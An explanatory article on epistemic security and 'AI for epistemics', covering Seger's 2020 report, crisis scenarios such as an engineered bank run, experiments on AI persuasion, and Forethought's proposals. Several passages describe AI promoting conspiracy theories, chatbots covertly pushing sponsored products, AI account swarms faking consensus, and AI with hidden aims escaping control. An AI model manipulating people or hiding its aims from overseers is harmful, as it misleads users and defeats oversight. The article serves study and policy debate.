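# Epistemic Security and AI for Epistemics: Protecting and Improving Collective Reasoning

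## The two terms and the 2020 report on epistemic security

Epistemics refers to how a person, group or society forms, checks and shares beliefs, and how well this leads to truth. Epistemic security is a society's ability to avert threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. AI for epistemics is the work of making AI systems answer more truthfully and building AI tools that help users reason better.

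A small failure of epistemic security happened at Oxford Circus in London in 2017. The city was already on a "severe" terrorist alert when two men shouted at each other on an Underground platform. False reports of gunshots spread on Twitter, and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded. Elizabeth Seger, in *Exploring epistemic security* (2022), uses the case to show that a perceived danger can do much of the damage of a real one. An example of AI for epistemics would be a chatbot that helps someone who has read that a supplement cures migraine. It would report what the trials found and how sure anyone can be, and would not agree just because the question sounded hopeful.

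Epistemic security aims to defend collective reasoning and AI for epistemics aims to improve it, and the two were developed by different communities. Most work on epistemic security is part of UK security and democracy policy. For example, *Epistemic security 2029* (2025), from the London think tank Demos, treats it as a matter of robust "information supply chains" and recommends changes to media regulation and election rules. AI for epistemics comes from people who work on AI strategy and forecasting, including the researcher Lukas Finnveden and the research group Forethought. The two communities have always had some contact. Seger's group had discussed some of its ideas with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. In 2026, Seger and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio joined Yang, Casper and many others in writing *AI Epistemic Risks*, on the dangers that AI poses to humanity's ability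 to form accurate beliefs.

Epistemic security is easy to confuse with cybersecurity and cognitive security. Cybersecurity keeps intruders out of computers and networks. Cognitive security means defending a nation against hostile influence on what its people believe, whereas epistemic security also covers honest mistakes and the everyday working of newspapers and laboratories. The philosopher Andrew Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, traces the term "cognitive security" to a 2017 RAND Corporation report for a US Senate committee.

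### The 2020 report

The first full treatment of epistemic security was *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), a 112-page report by Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin, Gavin Pearson, Mark Briers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helena Bacon. It was a joint project of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute, which published it, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the UK Ministry of Defence. The report built on an earlier series of workshops whose participants included the technology theorist Eric Drexler. Five days after it appeared, the ministry published its *MOD S&T Strategy 2020* (2020), which warned of new adversaries "who actively undermine our democracy and society".

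Seger and colleagues call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes behind reliable information. Because this definition concerns processes, a society could meet it and still be wrong about many things, as long as its ways of finding out worked. Seger's later definition, in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), is looser and refers to a society's collective ability "to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". The difference matters if, for example, local newspapers close for lack of advertising. The 2020 definition covers that loss only once someone has classed it as a threat, whereas the 2026 definition covers it immediately. The later definition also comes close to describing the purpose of AI for epistemics.

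One of four themes that recurred in the workshops is that new technology makes it easier to spread falsehood, both on purpose and by accident. The report calls people who do it on purpose adversaries and people who do it by accident, often with good intentions, blunderers. Seger gives an example of each in a popular essay, reprinted by the Kenyan newspaper The Star as *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022). Her adversary is a political campaign that fakes incriminating video of a rival. Her blunderer is a vaccine researcher, wary of side effects and distrustful of medical authority, whose slightly alarmist remark in an interview spreads on social media and sets off a campaign against vaccination.

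The blunderer is harder to deal with. If the researcher had been right about the side effect, the remark would have looked the same at the time, and a system built to stop blunderers would have blocked a useful warning. CSER's account of the report lists the "muzzling of important information sources" among the factors that damaged trust in health authorities during COVID-19.

Scarce attention is another theme of the report. The Dominican scholar Vincent of Beauvais was already lamenting "the multitude of books" in 1255, but the internet has put far more hard-to-check material in front of everyone. Governments, journalists and interest groups compete for attention, and material that appeals to emotion and existing beliefs tends to get it. Providers of information therefore give up some truthfulness to reach more people.

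Overload also helps insular communities grow. People short of time listen to those who resemble them, and social media makes such people easy to find. A group with a strong identity can then persist while rejecting whatever challenges it. Seger calls the result "bounded rationality", a term economists use more broadly for any limit on the information, time and brainpower a person brings to a decision. She means more narrowly that people cannot reason from relevant facts they never encounter. The essay explains how these bubbles form but gives no figures on how many people live in them.

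Lastly, sources have become harder to judge. People decide whom to trust using shortcuts, such as how many others believe a claim, whether their own community believes it, and how the speaker looks and sounds. These shortcuts work fairly well but are easy to exploit. Automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular, and faked speech lacks the small tics that reveal a liar. Fakes do harm even when nobody believes them, because people can claim that a recording is fake when it suits them. Seger notes in *Exploring epistemic security* that claims of faked video have helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

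### Mapping a crisis

The method was to invent crises and take them apart. Organisers from CSER and Dstl, with participants who worked on misinformation, information technology and crisis response, developed six scenarios:

- a global health crisis
- a character assassination
- a state fake news campaign
- an economic collapse
- xenophobic ethnic cleansing
- "epistemic babble"

For each scenario, the group listed the actors and interest groups, looked for weak points in how information is produced and exchanged, and drew a map of how someone might interfere. In the health crisis map, as CSER describes it, adversaries appear in red, groups working to contain the crisis in blue, and the public and other affected groups in green, with lines showing how each influences the others. Once the map shows the weak points of both red and blue groups, participants mark in yellow where an intervention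 might help. Red-teaming is the part of the exercise in which people think the scenario through from the adversary's side.

Unlike the other five, epistemic babble needs no particular crisis or enemy. The general population has lost the ability to tell truth from fiction, even though plenty of information is available. Elsewhere, Seger gives the example of a person who receives a text message warning of a nuclear strike on the nearest city, and whose first instinct is to assume it is fake. The damage comes more from people disbelieving true statements than from believing false ones. Constant warnings about deepfakes could therefore push a society towards babble. Buzzell makes a related point that foreign influence campaigns can achieve their purpose by being discovered, because evidence of some manipulation justifies suspicion of everything else.

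### What the authors recommend

The seven recommendations cover different parts of the system. One would give adversaries and blunderers stronger incentives not to spread falsehoods. CSER's examples are penalties for knowingly spreading false information and fines for information organisations that skip minimum fact-checking.

Two of the report's recommendations concern the information that reaches the public. The report recommends developing methods that help people identify trustworthy sources, perhaps by certifying organisations that do all they practicably can to distribute well-founded information. It also recommends finding ways to "signal boost" reliable information that people need for decisions, through channels that don't also boost unreliable material. The models are scientific replication, journalistic fact-checking and courts' standards of evidence.

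Two more recommendations are that governments monitor information systems, so they can detect hostile action quickly in tense periods, and develop the capacity to do the mapping and red-teaming described above. The remaining two are that governments build working relationships with a range of experts before a crisis and invest in interdisciplinary research groups and networks.

The 2020 report warns against treating these threats as a list with one fix each. It argues that a society usually has several weaknesses at once, and that a cure for one can aggravate another. For example, one of its own proposals, a fine for inadequate fact-checking, might make newspapers more careful but also slower, and rumours spread while they check. Correcting a false story can also do harm if the timing is wrong. In the research that Buzzell reviews, officials who rebut a story too early help to spread it,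 and those who wait too long cannot dislodge it.

This holistic view seems right, but if everything is connected, it becomes hard to say which measure to fund first, or what result would show that a measure had failed. The report's closing section goes into most detail on mapping and red-teaming. This is consistent with the argument and helps a minister understand the system, but it gives little guidance on how to rank the measures.

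### Seger's rising threshold

In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) argues that the present level of epistemic security need not be dire, and the threats to it need not grow, for the problem to deserve priority. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, and a cause area is a field that funders might choose to support.) Her reason is that the "threshold level" is rising. This is the level of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for and respond to the risks it faces.

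Seger's concern is that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, whereas the usual concern is that the level it has is falling. A society whose level is flat or slowly improving can therefore still have too little. This fits with her remark in 2022 that in one respect the world is more epistemically secure than ever, because good information has never been so easy to make and share. The organisers' *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* reports that when she presented the argument at a 2023 Stanford conference, she split epistemic security into three features: how accessible information is, how safe the information environment is, and how sensitive recipients are to the difference between good and bad information. Access has improved enormously, but she wrote in her 2022 article that telling true from false in an unsafe environment is "where we struggle".

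The argument holds only if future risks demand more shared understanding than past ones did, either because they are graver or because they leave less time, and if handling them depends on wide public cooperation. Handling a pandemic plainly does. Seger's own example of averting an asteroid strike with "a well-aimed rocket or two" depends on it much less, if at all, since a few agencies could do it while half the public disbelieved in the asteroid. Better technology can also lower *T* rather than raise it. For example, a vaccine that blocks transmission after one dose requires less public trust than a year of distancing.

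Comparing *E* with *T* also requires a single scale, but her three features can move in opposite directions, and nobody has said how much extra access makes up for a given loss of discernment. Trond Arne Undheim, one of the Stanford organisers, called epistemic security a "fix all" strategy that might merit significant investment. But even if it would help with every risk, the next pound spent on it may do less good than a pound spent on, say, vaccine factories. The rising threshold is a good reason to look at the problem even when the trend in misinformation is flat, but without numbers it doesn't show that the problem should take priority over others.

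### Were the scenarios predictive?

Seger and her co-organisers have since run more workshops in the same format, with four scenarios for the UK. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), she writes that similar exercises had anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics like those of the 2024 Southport riots. In Southport, official information about an attack came late, false stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime, and unrest followed.

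The health scenario counts as a prediction only if it came before the pandemic. The 2020 report appeared seven months after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, and Seger's article doesn't date the workshop that produced the scenario. A dated record from 2019 would be some evidence of a prediction, but one from the summer of 2020 would not. The Southport riots did happen after the report. However, the closest of the six scenarios is presumably the one about xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and the riots, though serious, did not amount to that. They resemble the scenario in their mechanism (an information vacuum, then rumour, then violence against a minority), which people who study riots already knew about.

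Seger's article reports two scenarios that came true but does not count those that did not, and it gives no probabilities or deadlines by which to count them. Leaving out the misses can make forecasts look much more accurate than they were. A standard measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose the participants had given each of their six scenarios a 90% chance and two had happened. They would score a nearly perfect 0.01 on those two alone, but 0.54 on all six, which is much worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving every scenario a 50% chance. Seger also writes of one newer scenario that if it has not yet materialised, this is because "the right combination of factors has not yet aligned", a claim that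 no outcome could contradict.

Perhaps scenarios shouldn't be judged as predictions. *Unfogging the Future* describes Dstl's scenario work as "exploring uncertainty with the aim of informing decisions", since the future isn't set. On that description, a scenario can be useful even if it never happens, just as a fire drill is useful without a fire. The test would then be whether the weak points on the map were real, and whether authorities that fixed them coped better than those that didn't.

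### Knowledge as a security matter

Calling epistemic problems a security issue invites the state to intervene in what citizens say and believe. Advocates of free expression see this danger as already present. Internet Governance Project's *Misinformation about disinformation* (2021) objects that the word "disinformation" has come to cover propaganda, plain error, conspiracy theories, hate speech and extremism, and that this broad usage helps make a case for mass surveillance and coercive policy. The Future of Free Speech's *EU Democracy Shield Response* (2025) warns that measures against disinformation can add to the democratic backsliding they aim to prevent.

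Buzzell's version is more careful, and he does not oppose state action. He describes a dilemma between narrow and broad views of cognitive security. A narrow view misses most of the threats, because they arise quickly and outside the areas that security agencies normally watch. A broad view "risks authoritarianism", because people also use information systems to joke, parody and dissent, and nobody can judge such speech by how many true propositions it yields. Most of his evidence concerns efforts that backfired. During the pandemic, at least two major platforms for a time removed all content that probed the origin of the virus, which lent support to the claims of censorship that were eroding trust. In April 2022 the US government announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Critics attacked the idea of disinformation itself as partisan, and the government paused the board within weeks and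 then closed it.

Buzzell concludes that governments should stop trying to filter out bad content and should work on causes such as who owns and controls the platforms. He calls the first approach "shallow" and the second "deep". The deep approach would interfere less with speech and considerably more with companies. He thinks much of it would be stewardship of a shared resource, and he largely dismisses the complaint that it is paternalistic.

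Seger and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty, writing that judgements about which information is reliable and relevant will usually benefit from the input of diverse communities and interest groups. CSER adds that boosting reliable information means engaging "head-on" with different views of what makes information true and useful. Seger also discussed the possible harms of the "securitization of knowledge" in an interview on the podcast Futurized (2024).

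But that call for input belongs to the recommendation on boosting reliable information, where the state's power over speech is mildest. The stronger proposals are elsewhere: penalties, fines, and monitoring of what CSER calls "emerging claims and narratives that could undermine collective action". The report also asks for diversity of discipline and viewpoint among the experts who would advise government, which helps against groupthink. Neither kind of diversity limits the state's power. A government could consult every community in the country and still fine a newspaper for running a true story without the required checks. Power would be limited by a court that could overturn a penalty, a certifying body that ministers could not dismiss, or a rule that honest error is never an offence. That rule is especially pressing because the category of blunderer places sincerely mistaken citizens beside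 hostile states, in a document that a defence agency helped to produce.

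## A bank-run scenario and the experiments on AI persuasion

In September 2025, Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government. They used the mapping method from the 2020 report to analyse four invented crises. In the first, false information sets off a run on British banks. In the second, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and deepfakes make a minority community appear responsible. In the third, the legal system breaks down after corrupted digital records leave courts with evidence nobody can verify. In the fourth, a foreign technology superpower uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

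Seger and five co-authors published the results in January 2026. They picked out seven areas for intervention that came up in all four crises:

- local and regional news
- media and information literacy
- proof of where content and data come from, such as digital signatures and watermarks
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- management of the risks from advanced AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
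- government contingency plans that cover failures of information as well as physical ones

Appearing in all four crises shows that a measure is widely useful, but it could still help only a little in each.

### The bank run, step by step

Seger's most detailed scenario is a bank run. It begins with hostile states slowly wearing down confidence in British financial institutions through exaggerated but plausible stories. Then some small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light. The adversaries present them as evidence of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures. Customers rush to withdraw or transfer their money, and the banks' digital systems buckle. Finally, one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes the rescue as proof that the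 banks are collapsing.

Bank runs are unusual because a false belief that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. Banks lend out most of what customers deposit, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone on the same day. Customers who don't believe a rumour may still join the queue if they think other customers believe it.

Seger's precedent is Metro Bank, where customers withdrew money in 2019 after false rumours about its stability circulated on WhatsApp. The bank was solvent, but a real fall in its share price made the rumours more credible. This is good evidence that a half-true rumour can cause withdrawals. But the bank survived, and Seger mentions neither a hostile state nor a deepfake in her account of the case. For the deepfakes, she cites an investment scam in which criminals impersonated the consumer journalist Martin Lewis and one victim lost £76,000.

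Researchers have measured how far AI can shift people's opinions, how well it can mislead them with true statements, and how often it gets them to act, but no experiment has tested the whole bank-run scenario.

### How far AI moves opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (Science, 2025), reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes while the model argued for it, and rated it again. Their final ratings were on average 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This figure measures movement along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.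 A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained for GPT-4o, one of the models.

Giving the model personal information so it could tailor its messages to each person added less than half a point, though much of the public worry had been about such tailoring. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Further training after the main run mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart. The best of eight prompting strategies was to tell the model to provide facts and evidence.

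Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but their claims became less accurate as the number grew. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Lying doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people, since another model that was told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

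In a smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. Their result probably deserves more weight because their sample was far larger than most in this field.

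Votes seem harder to move than opinions on issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that favoured one of the top two candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish elections. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. This is a small shift, but the effects were larger than video advertisements usually produce. About a third of the shift remained more than a month later. Nature Asia points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put them on guard.

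These experiments did not show whether a skilled human could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes. The debaters among them, including four world champions, chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

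| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to be volume. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation with their sense that their partner had made things up.

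Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An adversary who wanted to erode trust in banks over a year would have to keep having conversations with people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

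### The same ability in the service of truth

The best-known experiment on AI persuasion used AI to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it. A control group talked with the AI about something else. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

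*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the article because the authors had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. Follow-up studies suggest that the effect doesn't depend on special trust in AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method works even when people think the AI is a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

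*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told an AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, and the difference in size was not statistically reliable. The ordinary version, with safeguards, had about the same effects. The study had no control group, so these figures only compare belief before and after the conversation, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change among people who talked about something else.

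Debunking still had some advantages. Arguing against a theory produced very large changes of mind more often than arguing for it, and had a much bigger effect on what people said they would post on social media. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracies fell to 4.55 points, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. GPT-5.2, one of four newer models tested, mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, which left people less convinced than before.

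The remaining 4.55 points matter for the bank run because an AI that makes only accurate claims can still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context. The adversaries in the scenario do this with the thefts, and a fact-checker would have to confirm that the thefts happened.

In these experiments, after a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, and participants had just learned that the first AI had misled them. In the bank run, the correction would come from officials the public no longer believed, possibly after depositors had withdrawn their money.

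### From opinions to withdrawals

Withdrawing savings is an action, and what changes opinions may not be what gets people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

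The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, though it still worked. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who already had. If this carries over to banking, an adversary would need one kind of message to make customers uneasy and another to get uneasy customers to move their money.

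Two other experiments did involve money, though only small amounts. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by 7. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue. When a chatbot promoted sponsored titles, 61% chose one, and only 18% noticed the bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, fewer than 10% noticed. Moving one's savings is a bigger step than signing a petition or picking an e-book, but fear of losing those savings is also a stronger motive than any of these experiments supplied.

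All of these AI persuaders used text, and none posed as someone the participant knew or admired. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about deepfakes of trusted figures.

### From persuasion tools to swarms

Writers on AI risk were discussing AI persuasion before any of these experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that AI built to persuade could badly damage collective reasoning even if no AI was generally intelligent or had goals of its own. Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) for treating persuasive AI as partly separate from the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Both wrote before ChatGPT was released and had to reason largely from analogy.

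Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), warn of large groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the replies they get. Such a swarm can make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. This would be more effective at causing a bank run than any single conversation, because each customer is trying to guess what the others will do. The experiments above all paired one AI with one person, so they don't measure this effect.

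Google DeepMind's 2026 paper on AI agents as sources of knowledge adds two dangers that can arise without an adversary. One is dependence, where people rely on AI for so much of what they know that they lose the ability to check it. The other is uniformity of belief, where people who consult the same few models may come to share the same mistakes. Suppose that 101 financial journalists each misjudge one story in 20. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will almost never misjudge the same story, but if they all rely on one model with the same error rate, all 101 will be wrong about one story in 20.

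The evidence on dependence is thin and mixed. In their 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, as one would expect if dependence is a danger. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes or because they differ from other people in other ways.

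### How large is the danger?

Much of the case for doubt comes from the researchers who ran the experiments. They paid people to take part in a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the contest with human experts. Outside a study, most people can leave the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. If 2% of voters had one such conversation, and it worked as well as in the study, average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point that day and by about 0.04 points several months later.

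Spending on AI-made advertisements in the November 2026 US midterms is inconclusive too, because it shows that campaigns use the technology but not whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind. Advertisements are also one-way messages, while most of the experiments tested conversation.

Simple defences may help too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warning some participants before an AI tried to change their views cut its effect on them by about 46% across two studies. People also discount sources they think are partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the views of academic economists and persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. Suspicion of AI can therefore also make people less receptive to expert consensus.

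Persuasion doesn't require a captive audience, because hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Whoever controls those chatbots could influence their users without buying advertisements. Outsiders could use smaller models. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, then sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the small model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so an adversary need not get past the safeguards on the largest models. It also matters less in a crisis that the effects fade. An effect that is gone in a month can't do much to an election six months away, but it could still contribute to a bank run, which needs only a worried minority and a few days.

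The sceptics seem right about elections, at least for now. A persuader has to reach a large share of voters, hold their attention and repeat the message, and no experiment has shown AI doing all three outside a paid study. AI's effect on a bank run is harder to judge. It may not add much during the panic, since forwarded WhatsApp messages were enough to start withdrawals from Metro Bank. It could add more in the months beforehand, through repeated conversations or through accounts that pose as ordinary customers and create a false consensus. To test this, researchers would have to follow people for months while they chose whether and how often to talk to an AI.

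## The proposals of Finnveden and Forethought for AI that improves reasoning

The AI that talked people out of conspiracy theories did so on researchers' instructions, and in a later experiment it promoted such theories about as well. Lukas Finnveden has written two essays on how to make honest uses of AI prevail. Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, sees three ways in which AI could help people learn what is true and agree on it. First, people might come to trust an AI's honesty more than most humans', though for some systems this would take progress on alignment, the work of giving AI the aims its developers intend. Second, AI would make thorough investigation much easier. Societies already tend to agree when the evidence is overwhelming, and AI could assemble overwhelming evidence on much harder questions. Third, experimenters can control what an AI has seen, which is very difficult with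 a person. They can withhold the answer to a question, check whether the AI finds it, and so learn which ways of reasoning work.

He also sees three ways AI could do harm. First, it could become better than any human at persuasion, so that what people believe depends more on who controls the AI than on what is true. Second, people might ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find repugnant, some of which could be correct, and communities might press their members to do so. Third, people with badly mistaken beliefs have until now had some tendency to lose influence, but if AI makes all the decisions that someone's power depends on, that person's beliefs can deteriorate without reducing their power. Finnveden isn't sure how much this tendency has mattered in the past.

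In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, August 2024), Finnveden explains why he cares so much about using AI to improve reasoning. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take over but many powerful people underestimate the danger. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. He makes a similar argument about human extinction, since most powerful people oppose it and could probably stop the rest from causing it.

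The head of an AI company might correctly believe that its next model has a 5% chance of escaping control, and that a rival will build a similar model within months whatever her company does. Going ahead may look reasonable to her, although everyone would be safer if both companies stopped. Accurate beliefs alone don't solve this problem. Finnveden's estimate allows for such cases, since he expects the risk to fall but not vanish. Someone who worries more about races could reasonably expect a smaller fall.

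It is also somewhat odd to ask AI whether AI is dangerous. Finnveden answers that developers may have aligned current systems but still worry about more capable ones, or may be able to trust an AI on questions where people can spot-check the answers.

### Why start early

One reason for urgency is that AI may create problems before it can help with them. Current AI learns best where feedback is clear, and Finnveden suspects that inventing a dangerous technology gives clearer feedback than working out a good policy for it. He also thinks early choices could have lasting effects.

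Reputation takes years to build, so an institution that people will need to trust in a crisis should start its track record well before. One of Finnveden's models for such an institution is the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on the president's budget staff. Another is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its reasoning for others to check.

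Poor reasoning can also reinforce itself, because people who reason badly are bad at judging which methods would help them and may choose whichever one lets them keep their current views. Finnveden worries most about ethics and other parts of philosophy, where no outside test would reveal the mistake.

Finnveden also argues that people may find it easier to agree on how to test an AI analyst before they know its conclusions, behind what he calls a veil of ignorance. Two sides in a dispute over the minimum wage, for example, might agree on a test today because each expects the analyst to support its position. Once the AI has given its verdict, the losing side has a motive to attack the method. This seems right, but the agreement would not be binding, and AI verdicts are getting easier to predict now that chatbots answer questions on most controversies.

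### Which abilities to speed up

Finnveden's technical proposals are a form of differential development, which means speeding up helpful or protective capabilities relative to dangerous ones.

Finnveden's first distinction is between persuading people of true things and persuading them of anything at all. In 2024 he could cite a test in which models were better at persuading people of true claims than false ones. The later experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that this advantage may depend on how developers constrain their models.

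Finnveden also wants AI to get better at understanding the world relative to building new technology. Understanding includes forecasting, policy and philosophy, while building includes coding, biological engineering and AI research itself. Building usually has quicker feedback and more precise mathematics, is easier to split into specialised parts, and is less political. An engineer can find out in a minute whether a program runs, but a policy adviser may wait ten years for a result, which people may then dispute. Finnveden suspects, but is not sure, that favouring understanding is good, because he fears that new technology will lead to accidents and misuse.

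The last contrast is between knowledge that developers can use and knowledge that only the AI can use. An AI trained to predict share prices might form excellent hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only its price predictions. If the AI had aims of its own, that hidden knowledge could help it surprise people. Finnveden therefore favours research on scalable oversight, which helps people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and on ways to draw out what a model knows.

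For its benefits to last, a project should address a problem that more computing power won't solve anyway, and do work that industry isn't about to do better. A hand-built sequence of prompts that helps today's model write better summaries probably fails both tests. Experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth do better on both, since they need human participants and have no obvious buyer.

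### A few months' lead

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt are less concerned about short-lived benefits, arguing in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that an improvement can be worth making if it comes at a critical time, even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete. They focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and group the useful tools into three clusters.

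Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, help people anticipate problems. Coordination tools help them agree on a response. For example, AI delegates could try out far more versions of a treaty than human negotiators have time for, and an AI inspector could verify compliance without leaking what it saw. Risk-specific tools then carry out part of the response, for example by automating alignment research or screening for dangerous pathogens. Coordination tools partly address the worry about races, because they apply to cases where well-informed rivals still can't trust each other.

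A lead of a few months could matter because AI is changing fast, and because the lead could reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive. Suppose AI that can design a dangerous virus will exist in June, and a system that catches orders for the virus's DNA will exist in August. Building the system three months earlier, in May, would prevent two months without a defence.

Speeding things up also needs no consensus. A single team can build a helpful tool, whereas slowing a technology requires stopping everyone who might develop it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that slowing things down turns people who want the technology into opponents, while almost everyone welcomes a beneficial tool. This holds for building tools but much less for getting them used. A team that writes treaty-verification software, for example, cannot make two governments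 rely on it. Vaintrob said on Forethought's podcast that she often worries about whether such tools will be adopted.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that perhaps around 30% of people working on existential risk should already make AI applications their focus, with that share later rising to more than half. The figure covers all three clusters, including automated alignment research, not just epistemics. It is a rough judgement. They argue that the area is neglected and that many people can work on it in parallel, but they don't calculate what other existential risk work would lose.

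### Five tools and what one would cost

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools for collective reasoning:

- Community notes for everything would attach short, sourced context to misleading material anywhere on the internet, if readers of differing views found it helpful.
- Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that mislead through loaded language, selective quotation or misreported sources.
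- Reliability tracking would score public figures on whether their factual claims were accurate, their predictions came true and they kept their promises.
- Epistemic virtue evals would test AI models for bias, flattery and manipulation, for instance by swapping the political side in an otherwise identical question.
- Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence.

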